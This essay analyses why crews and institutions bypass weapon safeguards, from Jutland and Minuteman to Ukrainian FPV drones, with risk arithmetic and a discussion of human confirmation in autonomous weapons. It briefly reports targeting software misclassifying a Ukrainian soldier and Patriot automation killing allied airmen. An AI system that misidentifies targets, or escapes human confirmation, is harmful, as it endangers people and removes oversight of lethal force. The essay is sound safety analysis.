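Ukraine turned to armed drones partly to offset Russia's advantage in artillery, as OSW's *Game of drones* (2025) explains. Crews first dropped hand grenades and adapted launcher grenades from camera drones. They then came to rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target while watching through an onboard camera. In its wartime report *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine claims that FPV drones cause 60 per cent of Russian losses and that Ukrainian factories can make more than 8 million of them a year.

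A grenade or shell made for another weapon may have a safe-and-arm device that arms only after detecting signs of launch that a drone does not produce. If a workshop adapts the munition or builds a new one, the original safety analysis no longer applies. A munition built without a safe-and-arm device poses the same danger to the crew as one whose device has been bypassed. The crew handles the munition while preparing the drone, often in the dark or under fire.

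Small risks also add up quickly at this scale. Suppose that crews launched 8 million drones in a year and that each gave its munition one opportunity to explode too soon. At the American limit of one failure in a million, there would be about

8,000,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 8

premature explosions. If each munition had only a single lock that failed once in a thousand times, there would be about 8,000. Nobody has published the real failure rate of improvised munitions, and factory capacity is not the same as drones launched, but the example shows why a risk that one crew might never notice could matter to an army.

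Reported accidents do not fill this gap. In July 2024 Andrei Marochko, a retired officer of the Russian-backed militia in Luhansk, claimed that two Ukrainian soldiers had died near the village of Hlyboke when a munition came loose from a converted civilian drone during take-off. He also said that the men's comrades had not tried to help them, a detail that suits propaganda. Lenta.ru's *В ЛНР заявили о гибели военных ВСУ из-за попытки запуска дрона* (2024) offers no evidence beyond his word.

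A better-documented case occurred in the Khmelnytskyi region of western Ukraine on 27 May 2026, when the munition of an interceptor drone, which hunts other drones, exploded during a Russian air attack. The explosion killed two Ukrainian soldiers and put a third in hospital, according to Euromaidan Press' *Two Ukrainian soldiers died during Russian drone attack* (2026). Investigators seized the control units and opened a criminal case for breaking the rules on handling weapons. 24 Канал's *Під час бойового завдання* describes that classification as preliminary. Investigators had not determined the cause, and nothing published shows that the munition was improvised.

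Sabotage can also cause an explosion among a drone crew. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that Russian operators died after using spools of fibre-optic cable with explosives hidden inside. Supposed volunteers had passed such equipment to Russian units, and earlier operations had used booby-trapped goggles for drone pilots. Crews have handled so many improvised munitions that unsafe ones have probably killed some of them, but none of these incidents proves it.

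### From workshop munitions to approved ones

Ukraine has moved towards standard munitions, at least officially. Its defence ministry "codifies" a weapon by approving it for issue to the armed forces. While Shmyhal was defence minister, the ministry announced that it had codified 370 new types of munition under an experimental programme, 250 of them for drones and other uncrewed systems. *Ukraine introduces 370 new types of munitions, 250 of them for drones* adds that faster procedures had cut authorisation to a few days. *Innovative UAS, UGVs, and ammunition* (2026) reports that the ministry codified another 216 types of ammunition in the first half of 2026, which is more than one a day.

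A factory munition with an approved specification should be more consistent than one that soldiers assemble near the front. But the totals do not show how many of these munitions have two independent locks or an arming delay long enough to protect the crew.

The ministry has also been reducing its own checks. In March 2026 Fedorov announced simpler ammunition testing, to avoid repeating tests. For tactical drones, the ministry would accept the maker's own quality certificate and leave the maker entirely responsible for quality, according to UNN's *Ministry of Defense changes approach to codification*. Manufacturers can now approve their own technical specifications for explosives, although they must still confirm that the explosives are safe, according to UA.News' *Ukraine has simplified the regulations governing drones, electronic warfare equipment, and explosives*. Slow approval has its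 own risk, because soldiers waiting for an approved munition may keep using an improvised one.

A dispute in April 2026 showed the limits of relying on manufacturers. Robert Brovdi, Ukraine's top drone commander, publicly criticised the warheads used in a strike on Kadiivka. The drone's maker, Fire Point, replied that it bought them from other companies and that someone cut open every twentieth munition to verify that the whole batch was free of defects, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s top drone commander calls out warhead quality problems*. Such a sample cannot verify that. If ten warheads in a batch of 1,000 are defective, each has a 19 in 20 chance of escaping inspection, so the chance that inspectors miss all ten is about

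0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Brovdi's complaint was about damage to the target, not danger to the crew. The same arithmetic applies to safety locks, though even one faulty lock in a hundred would be far too many.

### Attacks that continue without a radio link

An FPV pilot normally steers the drone all the way to the target, so the drone crashes if jamming cuts the link on the way. With last-stage guidance software, the pilot picks out the target on the screen, and the drone then follows it without help for the last 100 to 1,000 metres.

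Breaking Defense (2025) summarises a study of these drones by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Ukraine contracted for nearly 2 million drones in 2024, and she could confirm AI guidance in only about 10,000 of them, roughly 0.5 per cent. Use has grown since then. *Ukranian Drones*, a reposted report from the front, describes self-guiding features in daily combat use during 2025. It reports more than 1,000 combat flights by that spring for one semi-autonomous model, the Bumblebee, but the number comes from the manufacturer's pamphlet.

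The most widely quoted hit rates also come from Bondar's study of March 2025. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports her estimate that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a crew would need one or two drones for each hit instead of about seven. But these estimates come from wartime use, not a controlled trial. Units may have given their few guided drones to better crews or saved them for easier targets, and the people who supply such figures want the drones to succeed.

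Bondar's CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that these systems typically do not find, select and engage a target entirely on their own. A drone that pursues only the target its pilot has chosen is therefore not a fully autonomous weapon system. It comes closer to being one if its software loses that target and locks onto something else.

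The pilot may be able to call off the attack while the link lasts, if the drone's design allows it. Once the link is lost, no order can reach the drone and the attack goes ahead, whereas losing the link used to end an attack by accident.

This matters more over longer distances. At an assumed speed of 20 metres a second, the drone needs five seconds to cover 100 metres and 50 seconds to cover 1,000. In 50 seconds a person can walk about 70 metres, far enough to reach the vehicle the drone is chasing. The soldiers inside could also get out and surrender.

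Jamming forces a drone pilot to confirm the target earlier and from farther away, and stronger jamming increases that distance. If an enemy's jammer covers the last 800 metres, the pilot must decide before the drone enters that zone, when the target is harder to see. Unless the camera can zoom, an object at 1,000 metres looks a tenth as wide on the screen as it does at 100 metres and takes up about a hundredth as much space.

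Armies have other ways to counter jamming. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes drones whose operators can switch among six radio bands to keep control, and one that navigates by recognising landmarks. This automates navigation but not the choice of target. Some FPV drones trail a fibre-optic cable that radio jamming cannot affect, so their pilots can change their minds until the last moment.

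Ukrainians often add the guidance to an ordinary FPV drone as a separate module, a practice Bondar and other speakers discuss in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*. Two drones of the same model may therefore give their pilots very different degrees of control, which complicates any legal review of modified weapons. A commander would need to know which module each drone carries to tell when its pilot can no longer stop it.

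### Have soldiers disabled human confirmation?

Soldiers may have a motive to remove a confirmation step, because it takes time and may need a radio link that jamming can cut. But none of the evidence above documents a case of this.

Bondar, however, told GZERO Media that a person still gives the final confirmation. Software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian, and although nobody died, the Ukrainians who saw the mistake concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. She described this as more a matter of safety than of ethics. Soldiers have good reason to keep the confirmation step, since the software could misidentify them too. But this is one analyst's account of general practice, and there may be exceptions in a force with hundreds of suppliers and many unit workshops. Russia is also developing military AI, partly by adapting freely available Western and Chinese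 models, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Russian soldiers may follow different rules.

The existence of an autonomous mode does not show whether anyone bypassed a safety control. If a manufacturer builds a drone that does not require confirmation, its users have no confirmation step to disable. If a pilot chooses a target and the drone completes the attack after jamming cuts contact, the pilot has still confirmed the target, but earlier than he would have without jamming. To prove a bypass, an investigator would have to show that the approved design required confirmation and that someone removed the requirement before launch. The drone would be the best evidence, but a successful attack destroys it.

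## What the cases share and where they differ

There is no evidence that soldiers have removed a confirmation step from a self-guiding drone, but most of the earlier bypasses are documented well enough to compare. The table includes the Mark 6 torpedo trigger, although it was not a safety feature. Forrestal appears twice because different people made the decisions about the rocket and the bombs.

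| Case | Safeguard | What it protected | Pressure | Permission | Could command see it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleshort on an Army generator | Automatic shutdowns | The generator | Keeping a radar powered | Designed in | Yes, a lamp shows it | No accident reported |
| Jutland, 1916 | Closed cordite cases and flashproof doors | Ship and crew | Rapid fire | Locally tolerated | Yes, according to Lambert | Probably helped destroy three ships |
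| Mark 6 exploder, 1941–43 | Magnetic trigger | Nobody; it was meant to do more damage | Torpedoes that exploded early | Concealed, later ordered | Only partly, until the order | Captains largely right |
| Argentine bombs, 1982 | Arming delay | The attacking aircraft | Very low attacks | Unknown | Unknown | Alteration unproven |
| Minuteman, 1962 | Second control centre | Command authority | Cuban missile crisis | Ordered | Military command ordered the result; civilian knowledge unclear | No accidental launch |
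| Minuteman codes, to 1977 | Secret unlock code | Command authority | Fear of blocking a wartime launch | Written into the checklist | Military command could; McNamara said he did not know | No unauthorised launch |
| Forrestal's rocket, 1967 | Plug and pin | Ship and crew | Faster launches | Plug approved on board, early pin removal tolerated | Captain did not know | Fire that killed 134 |
| Forrestal's bombs, 1967 | Bombs that resist fire | Ship and crew | Shortage of newer bombs | Accepted by the captain | Yes | Deadlier fire |
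| Patriot, 2003 | Human check on launches | Friendly aircraft | Little time, trust in the computer | Modes permitted | Modes yes, weakness of the check poorly | Three airmen killed |
| John S. McCain, 2017 | Two-person transfer of steering | Own ship and others nearby | Distrust of a complex system | Designed in | Mode yes, its risk poorly | Ten sailors killed |
| Drones in Ukraine | Position broadcast and flight limits | Civilian airspace | Enemy fire on operators | Locally tolerated | Probably | Operators harder to find; lives saved unknown |

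The torpedo case is the only one in which crews clearly hid a bypass from their superiors, and the captains in that case were largely right. In the fatal cases, someone with authority usually knew of the changed practice or had approved it, though often without understanding the danger. These cases show that telling a superior is not enough to make a bypass safe, but eleven cases are too few to show that secrecy does no harm.

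### Daily costs and rare benefits

A safeguard can cost a crew time every day and prevent an accident only once in several years. Suppose that connecting a rocket's plug at the catapult adds two minutes to each launch and prevents one accidental firing in 10,000 launches. A crew that launches 20 aircraft a day spends 40 minutes a day on the rule. If the crew drops it, the chance of getting through 150 days without an accident is still

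(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74.

With these invented numbers, a crew could save 100 hours on one cruise and return convinced that the rule was pointless.

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) models how whole organisations come to work this way. It represents work as movement within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push work away from economic failure, and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move work towards the safety boundary. People also constantly vary how they work, which gives them many chances to find shortcuts. A safety campaign pushes work back from the boundary, but only while the campaign lasts.

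Most hazardous systems have several defences, and breaching one of them usually has no visible effect. People therefore get no sign that they are closer to an accident, and the defences decay one by one.

The model fits the early plug connections on Forrestal and the open cordite cases at Jutland. It fits the Minuteman codes badly, because an unlock code added almost nothing to crews' daily work, and Strategic Air Command also feared a rare event, that a lock would fail in a war. It also fits the John S. McCain case badly, because saving the small effort of a two-person transfer was not why Sanchez chose backup steering.

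Rasmussen's examples are industrial and include the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl. Combat adds a danger that his three boundaries leave out. Slowing down in a factory generally makes an accident less likely, but a gun crew that slows down may give the enemy time to hit it first.

### Safeguards that do not fit combat

Some safeguards do harm in conditions their designers did not plan for. The generator's shutdowns, the Argentine arming delay and the drones' position broadcast all suit other conditions better. In 1962 the two-centre rule could not work at Malmstrom because the wing had only one finished centre. This kind of mismatch explains more rows of the table than any other cause.

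Poor design is a common cause in factories too. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) reports that workers often defeat safety devices because machines lack a safe way to set them up, adjust them or find faults. The practice is widespread even on newer machines. A two-year British study of computer-controlled machine tools, summarised in *Report why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, found that operatives often considered guards impractical and that poor machine design was a major influence on their behaviour.

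A crew can also say that a safety measure doesn't suit its work when the real problem is its own methods. The magazine rules before Jutland seemed incompatible with rapid fire until Grant's crews in Lion followed the rules and still fired rapidly.

Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* provides more exact terms for cases where the safeguard involves automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is using it too little. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how people will then perform. Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) gives civilian examples of the first two. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

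The Patriot crews' trust in the computer was misuse, and the Army's untested assumption that the crews would correct the computer's errors was abuse. Parasuraman and Riley point out that abuse can lead operators into misuse and disuse.

Sanchez's avoidance of computer-assisted steering looks like disuse, which the Navy had encouraged by installing a complicated system with frequent alarms. The term fits the torpedo captains less well, because "under-use" implies that they should have relied on the magnetic trigger more, and it was too unreliable for that. None of the terms covers the drone broadcast, which endangered operators because it worked.

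### What superiors reward

The wish to please superiors may not explain why subordinates broke rules, even though admirals wanted rapid fire, squadron commanders on Forrestal wanted quicker launches, and General Power wanted missiles on alert. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her study of the space shuttle Challenger with a similar explanation and had to give it up.

Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed, and all seven people aboard died. A presidential commission described managers who had broken NASA's own rules to keep to the launch schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she studied the three most controversial alleged violations closely and found that all three actions complied with the rules. For example, the commission was angry that a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch restriction, but at NASA a waiver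 was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra engineering review.

Vaughan found that for years, when shuttles came back with damaged seals, engineers first treated the damage as a sign of danger, then analysed it, and finally agreed with their managers that the risk was acceptable. The first such decision set a numerical standard, and each safe return made it a stronger precedent for accepting more damage. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that engineers repeatedly made fixes that seemed to work.

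Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance and gave three causes. First, the precedents created a shared belief that the seals were safe enough. Second, engineers and managers both regarded compromises between safety, cost and schedule as an ordinary part of the job. One engineer told investigators, "No one has to tell you that schedule is important". Third, the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was. The lowest level of review had thick packets of charts and day-long arguments, but the top level had two pages and ten minutes.

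Her theory is narrower than the common use of the phrase, which covers any group that gets used to breaking a rule. It fits the Army's growing confidence in Patriot's automatic mode after 1991. It partly fits the early plug connections on Forrestal. A board had approved those in writing, but there is no sign of a comparable engineering analysis.

Jutland is harder to classify. Beatty's officers claimed that crews had followed procedure, and Vaughan's experience is a reason to check that claim before dismissing it as a cover-up. But the fleet's hasty return to the magazine regulations counts against the claim, so only the looser sense of the phrase applies.

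Rewards from superiors don't explain every case. The torpedo captains' superiors wanted more sinkings but also ordered the captains to keep the trigger on, and a drone operator under shellfire has reason to hide even if no one encourages it.

### Relying on someone else's safeguard

The Forrestal board allowed early plug connections because it expected the safety pin to stay in. In a 1994 shootdown over Iraq, people across the whole operation made the same kind of assumption.

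An American-led coalition was keeping Iraqi aircraft out of northern Iraq. On 14 April two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters there and killed all 26 people aboard. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's auditors, the crew of the radar aircraft controlling the flights knew the helicopters were in the area but did not tell the fighter pilots. Each pilot made one pass, and the lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones.

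*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, identifies several safeguards that had weakened before the accident. Fighters were supposed to search the zone before other coalition aircraft entered. Commanders had exempted the helicopters, which often flew to a town just inside the zone, but had not told the fighter pilots. When an aircraft crossed into the zone, controllers normally passed it to a colleague responsible for that area. They did not do this for helicopters, probably because helicopters seldom went far in, but on 14 April these two flew deep into the zone.

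The commander of the operation thought the fighter pilots had the helicopters' schedule because he had seen it at the briefings of the F-16 squadron he flew with. That squadron's leader had gone out of his way to get the schedule, which the F-15 squadron had not done.

Snook, in *Friendly Fire*, attributes the accident to practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Leemann (2011), in *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, lists the three dimensions of Snook's model as time, the logic people act on, and how closely the groups involved depend on each other in a given situation. While groups have little to do with each other, each can adapt its rules to local work without harm. This becomes dangerous when an event suddenly makes them depend on each other, and each expects the others to be following the written rules.

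Snook concluded that everyone had behaved much as theory would predict, but officials who had worked on the operation told GAO that F-15 pilots lacked discipline. The pilots involved had orders to report the unknown aircraft to the airborne commander and did not do so. About a week earlier, headquarters had repeated that requirement after other F-15 pilots at first ignored an instruction to break off an interception.

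Leveson and colleagues also disagree with Snook about the handover. He attributes the failure partly to a broken computer terminal that separated the two controllers, but they note that controllers kept helicopters with the first controller even when the two sat side by side. This observation supports drift as an explanation more strongly than Snook's own account of the handover does. Helicopter pilots had noticed the drift, and had complained six months earlier that fighters were locking radar onto them too often.

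Practical drift also describes Forrestal well, since nobody compared the board's early plug connections with the sailors' early pin removal until a rocket fired. Rasmussen similarly observes that how far one person can safely go depends on which defences others have already breached. In the Patriot batteries, the Army relied on operators to catch the computer's mistakes while training them to trust it. Practical drift does not fit Minuteman in 1962, because Andrus knew which safeguard was missing.

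### Differences that matter in judging a bypass

The explanations above apply to both sensible and reckless bypasses. Whether a bypass was justified depends on what people could have known beforehand, how much they stood to gain and what they did about the added risk. By those standards, Ukrainian operators had a strong case for switching off the position broadcast. The officers at Malmstrom took more precautions, but they accepted a small risk of an enormous disaster for ten more warheads. At Jutland the risk was large, and Lion's example suggests that taking it gained nothing.

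It also matters who bears the risk. A crew that keeps an overheating generator running mainly risks the machine and itself. A turret crew that opened its cordite cases risked about a thousand shipmates, most of whom had no say and probably did not know. The Patriot batteries killed airmen who were not part of the unit. The drone modifications protected their operators, but the Russian software also switched off a warning about nearby crewed aircraft, which could endanger the people aboard.

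Software bypasses are often harder to see than mechanical ones. An officer walking past can notice an open magazine door and order it closed, but an altered drone may look the same as an unaltered one. However, the bypass of the Minuteman code panel was also easy to miss, even though the panel had physical wheels.

A change to a whole fleet carries a different kind of risk from a change by one crew. If 1,000 altered drones each have an independent one per cent chance of failing on a given day, about ten will fail, and their units will soon notice. If the drones instead share one server with a one per cent daily chance of failing and grounding them all, the average loss is still ten drones a day. But nothing happens on 99 days out of 100, so a run of good days is weak evidence that the system is safe. The 2025 attack on the Russian modification service showed that such shared failures occur.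 A fleet-wide change can also produce better evidence if everyone knows about it, as Nimitz's order on the magnetic trigger did.

### Why the cases give no rate

Disasters fill nearly half the rows of the table, but that does not mean nearly half of all bypasses end in disaster. A ship fire leads to an inquiry, and a historian may look into a captain who turned out to be right, but nobody investigates a bypass after which nothing happened.

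The distortion can be very large. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 crews that bypass a safeguard, five have a disaster, five prove to have been right, and nothing notable happens to the other 990. If historians hear of all ten dramatic cases but only ten of the quiet ones, disasters make up 5 of their 20 cases, or 25 per cent, although the true share is 0.5 per cent.

The same problem weakens the tests of the four explanations. They show which pressures were present when people bypassed safeguards, but a fair test would also need crews who faced the same pressure and kept their safeguards in place. Lion's crew did so after Grant's reforms, so the demand for rapid fire did not make the bypass inevitable, but one ship is not enough to establish how many others resisted.

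The theories have this weakness too, since they draw heavily on accidents. Vaughan noticed that the presidential commission had examined the engineering charts only for the boosters, where the words "acceptable risk" looked damning. She found the same words on charts for other shuttle components. More than 700 parts shared the boosters' category for the consequences of a failure, so the category was routine before the accident, even though it later sounded like a warning. Rasmussen adds that people almost never follow instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can slow an office down by working strictly to rule. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule, but this proves little about the cause.

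A survey of 840 workplace safety specialists gives some idea of how common bypassing can be in civilian work. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports their view that more than a quarter of machines in German factories had manipulated safeguards. It links the practice to about 10,000 injuries a year and finds that company managers mostly tolerate it. These are the specialists' estimates, and nobody counted the machines. *Prevent the defeating of safeguards*, a page from DGUV, the German accident insurers' association that ran the survey, also presents the share of machines as an estimate.

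An earlier German study, published in 2006, gave a higher figure, but accounts of it differ on what the figure measured. DGUV says that about 1,000 experts put tampering at 37 per cent or more of stationary industrial machines, whereas KANBrief applies the 37 per cent to protective devices. The difference matters because one machine can have several devices. If every machine had three guards and workers bypassed one guard in seven at random, the share of machines with at least one bypassed guard would be

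1 − (6/7)³ ≈ 0.37.

So 37 per cent of machines could correspond to only 14 per cent of guards. The apparent fall from 37 per cent to about a quarter may reflect differences in the questions asked or the kinds of machine covered.

The German figures suggest that bypassing is more than a rare lapse by a few bad workers. They cannot be used to estimate the rate in armed forces, where discipline is stricter, the equipment is different and crews may be under fire.

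## What bypassing does to safety assurances for autonomous weapons

Nobody knows how often armed forces bypass their safeguards. Every calculation of a weapon's safety still includes a rate of bypassing, because engineers who leave bypassing out are in effect setting the rate to zero.

A safety assurance holds only for a stated configuration and use. If a drone was tested over open desert with every safety check enabled, those tests are much weaker evidence about its safety over a town with one check disabled.

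### The arithmetic of two safeguards

Take an invented drone with a fault that would send it after the wrong target in one launch out of 10,000. Two independent safeguards can stop it, say a software limit on where it may attack and an operator who confirms the target. Each fails once in 100 times. An accident needs all three failures, so its probability per launch is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸,

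or one in 100 million.

Now let crews bypass each safeguard in 20 per cent of launches, with no connection between the two choices. A safeguard then does nothing in the launches where it is off, and fails in one in 100 of the rest:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208.

The chance that neither works is 0.208², or about 4.3 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent in the design. This raises the risk about 430-fold, to roughly one accident in 230,000 launches.

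Crews may well drop both safeguards together, because one motive can count against both, as the demand for rapid fire did at Jutland. If both are off in the same 20 per cent of launches, the chance that neither works is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01² ≈ 0.2,

and the risk rises about 2,000-fold, to one accident in 50,000 launches. Each safeguard is still on 80 per cent of the time, so an inspector who checked them separately would get the same figures as before and miss the difference.

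Even rare joint bypassing invalidates the original claim. If crews switched off both safeguards in one launch in 10,000, the risk would double. Bypassing also adds more risk when the safeguards are more reliable. Two safeguards that each failed half the time but were never bypassed would allow one accident in 40,000 launches. An army that had the far better pair but let crews switch both off in a fifth of launches would be only slightly safer than that.

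A commander at war might accept a risk of one accident in 50,000 launches, and might be right to. But the risk listed in the approval on file would still be one in 100 million, and experience would not correct that figure quickly. Even at the higher rate, with 10,000 launches a year, he would have an 82 per cent chance of no accident in any one year. If crews also falsified their reports, as some torpedo captains did, the cause of an accident would be missing from the files.

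The example probably understates the risk, because it treats the fault as equally likely whether or not the crew has bypassed anything. Jamming, damage and haste can cause faults and also give crews reasons to bypass controls.

### What autonomy adds

If a software update removed both safeguards from every drone in a fleet, every occurrence of the fault would cause an accident, and accidents would be 10,000 times as frequent as stated in the approval. A programmer could do this unintentionally by disabling a check while repairing something else, much as sailors using a file editor once did on a Navy system.

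The Pentagon has tightened its rules for one source of such mistakes. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026 a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record which AI models and versions they used, which could help an investigator find out when a safeguard disappeared. These rules apply to software developers, so they would probably not stop a unit from loading unofficial software onto its own drones.

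Outsiders cannot see whether a drone still waits for confirmation. An inspector would need its software or a realistic test to find out, and a foreign inspector is unlikely to get either. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), public information does not always show how much people were involved in particular attacks.

The missing safeguard may also be the human decision. A person is valuable as a second check partly because people and software tend to fail for different reasons. ARI, an American policy group, explains in an April 2026 paper that machine-learning models derive their rules from examples and can become unreliable, without warning, when conditions differ from those examples. A model trained on overhead images of Houston would do worse over Russia or Germany, and its confidence scores might not drop. A second program trained on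 the same images could repeat the error, just as two fuze locks that share a housing can fail together.

The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by two legal scholars, describes a Soviet officer who declined to report an incoming missile strike although his computer rated the warning as highly reliable. The warning was false, and he had considered information that the computer did not use.

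The same article also gives the opposing argument that machines can process more information than people and do not tire or get frightened. If this is true of a particular weapon, removing the human decision reduces safety less than the example suggests, and could even improve it. The army would still need new evidence to show this, because the old approval was based on a person making the decision.

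A human check can also weaken without any change to the weapon. If the operator in the example caught only half of the wrong targets instead of 99 in 100, the risk would be 50 times higher. The operator would still be at the console, like the Patriot crews in 2003, who had only nominal control.

Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, points out that an autonomous weapon's degree of autonomy may vary as it moves in and out of contact with its operators. A safety assurance that covers only flights with a working communications link therefore no longer applies once an enemy jams that link.

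### Who could switch the safeguards off

Most crews could not make such changes. A missile's targeting software may be encrypted and sealed inside the weapon, so a soldier cannot skip a check by pulling a pin or wedging a door open. An essay published by the Hoover Institution gives a more general reason, arguing that people have the most control over an autonomous weapon during political decisions and early research. Their role then shifts to testing and training, and the weapon is most autonomous when troops use it.

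On this view, a bypass is more likely to come from people with access to the design or the rules. A command can change how troops may use a weapon, a ministry can waive a test, and a supplier can send out new software.

The argument is persuasive for an expensive missile but less so for a cheap drone. In Ukraine, soldiers switched off a broadcast that the drone's maker had said nobody could switch off. But they mostly installed software that programmers elsewhere had written, and most crews could not design a supplier's guidance module themselves.

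A bypass ordered from above can be less dangerous than bypassing by crews. An order that removed one of the two safeguards from every drone in the hypothetical fleet would raise the risk 100-fold, a smaller increase than either pattern of crew bypassing would cause. Engineers who were told of the order could also recalculate the risk. The danger is greater if the order removes both safeguards or if nobody tells the engineers.

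American targeting doctrine shows how official policy could change the human role in decisions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. A person currently initiates an action, but the revision envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

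The doctrine describes a possible future, so it is not evidence that anyone has removed a safeguard. If the Pentagon had approved a weapon with a person starting each attack, and the weapon stayed in service under the new arrangement without a new assessment, its safety assurance would lapse.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 on AI in national security calls for contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Such contracts protect command authority, and Ukraine's trouble with its drone maker shows why an army would want that protection. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault might have to wait for permission before switching off the faulty function.

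Suppliers may refuse some military work altogether, and in 2026 one such refusal led to a court case. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes and in March labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, finding that it punished the company for its public criticism. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear it would alter Claude to block authorised tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Herbert Smith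 Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model, but that the court gave weight to the company's theoretical ability to send updates. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the company was still a risk because its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. June's memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with any AI company that wants to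 limit government use, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). A limit that a supplier builds into a model is a safeguard outside the army's control, and the supplier could loosen it as well as tighten it.

### The American directive

Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, is the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each attack.

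The directive calls for anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity that match the harm an unauthorised person could do. It also requires further testing after a modification to confirm that critical safety features still work. A large enough change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings can also require senior officials to review the weapon again.

These provisions are strongest against an intruder or a careless programmer. They are weaker against an authorised commander who decides that less human judgement is now appropriate, because the directive does not define "appropriate". They also depend on someone recognising a change. An update that goes through the Pentagon's own engineers should prompt a new test, but a crew that disables a check without reporting it will not request one.

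Hall, who was an autonomy analyst on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, described the reviews that supported the earlier version. Any munition that the services might use in joint operations needed a joint safety review covering its storage, handling, transport and use, and government lawyers reviewed its legality. Engineers were to complete the initial safety assurance before full development began. Hall thought this review process needed only minor modification for autonomy. Yet he wrote that operators found it increasingly difficult to predict how a system would perform against an enemy who adapts, which makes it risky to settle so much of the safety assurance before full development.

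On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive again and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version seems to have become public by late November. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That would rule out a weapon that ignores its commander, but it would not protect against a bypass ordered by the chain of command itself.

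ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, because with less time the operator would merely approve what the weapon had selected. Operational commanders could waive the minimum, and the law would exempt defensive systems that must react at once. The waiver would be a bypass built into the law, and the commander who used it could be held accountable. However, five seconds is very little time. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired even though it had between several seconds and a minute to decide.

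### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy requires a similar review.

The article does not mention tampering or human judgement. Reviewers consider human judgement under the general laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Lawyers disagree about whether a machine may make these assessments. According to the Lieber Institute article, some states and the International Committee of the Red Cross hold that the law requires human involvement in lethal decisions. Others say it requires competent and reasonable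 analysis, whether a person or a machine performs it. One country's reviewer might therefore reject a weapon that lacks a human confirmation step, while another's might approve it.

The Red Cross advises states to repeat a weapon's legal review after a change that alters its function, and removing the human decision would surely be such a change. But reviewers consider how an army expects to use a weapon and do not have to foresee every misuse. A secret bypass can therefore escape review altogether, because reviewers were not required to anticipate it and the crew does not want to report it.

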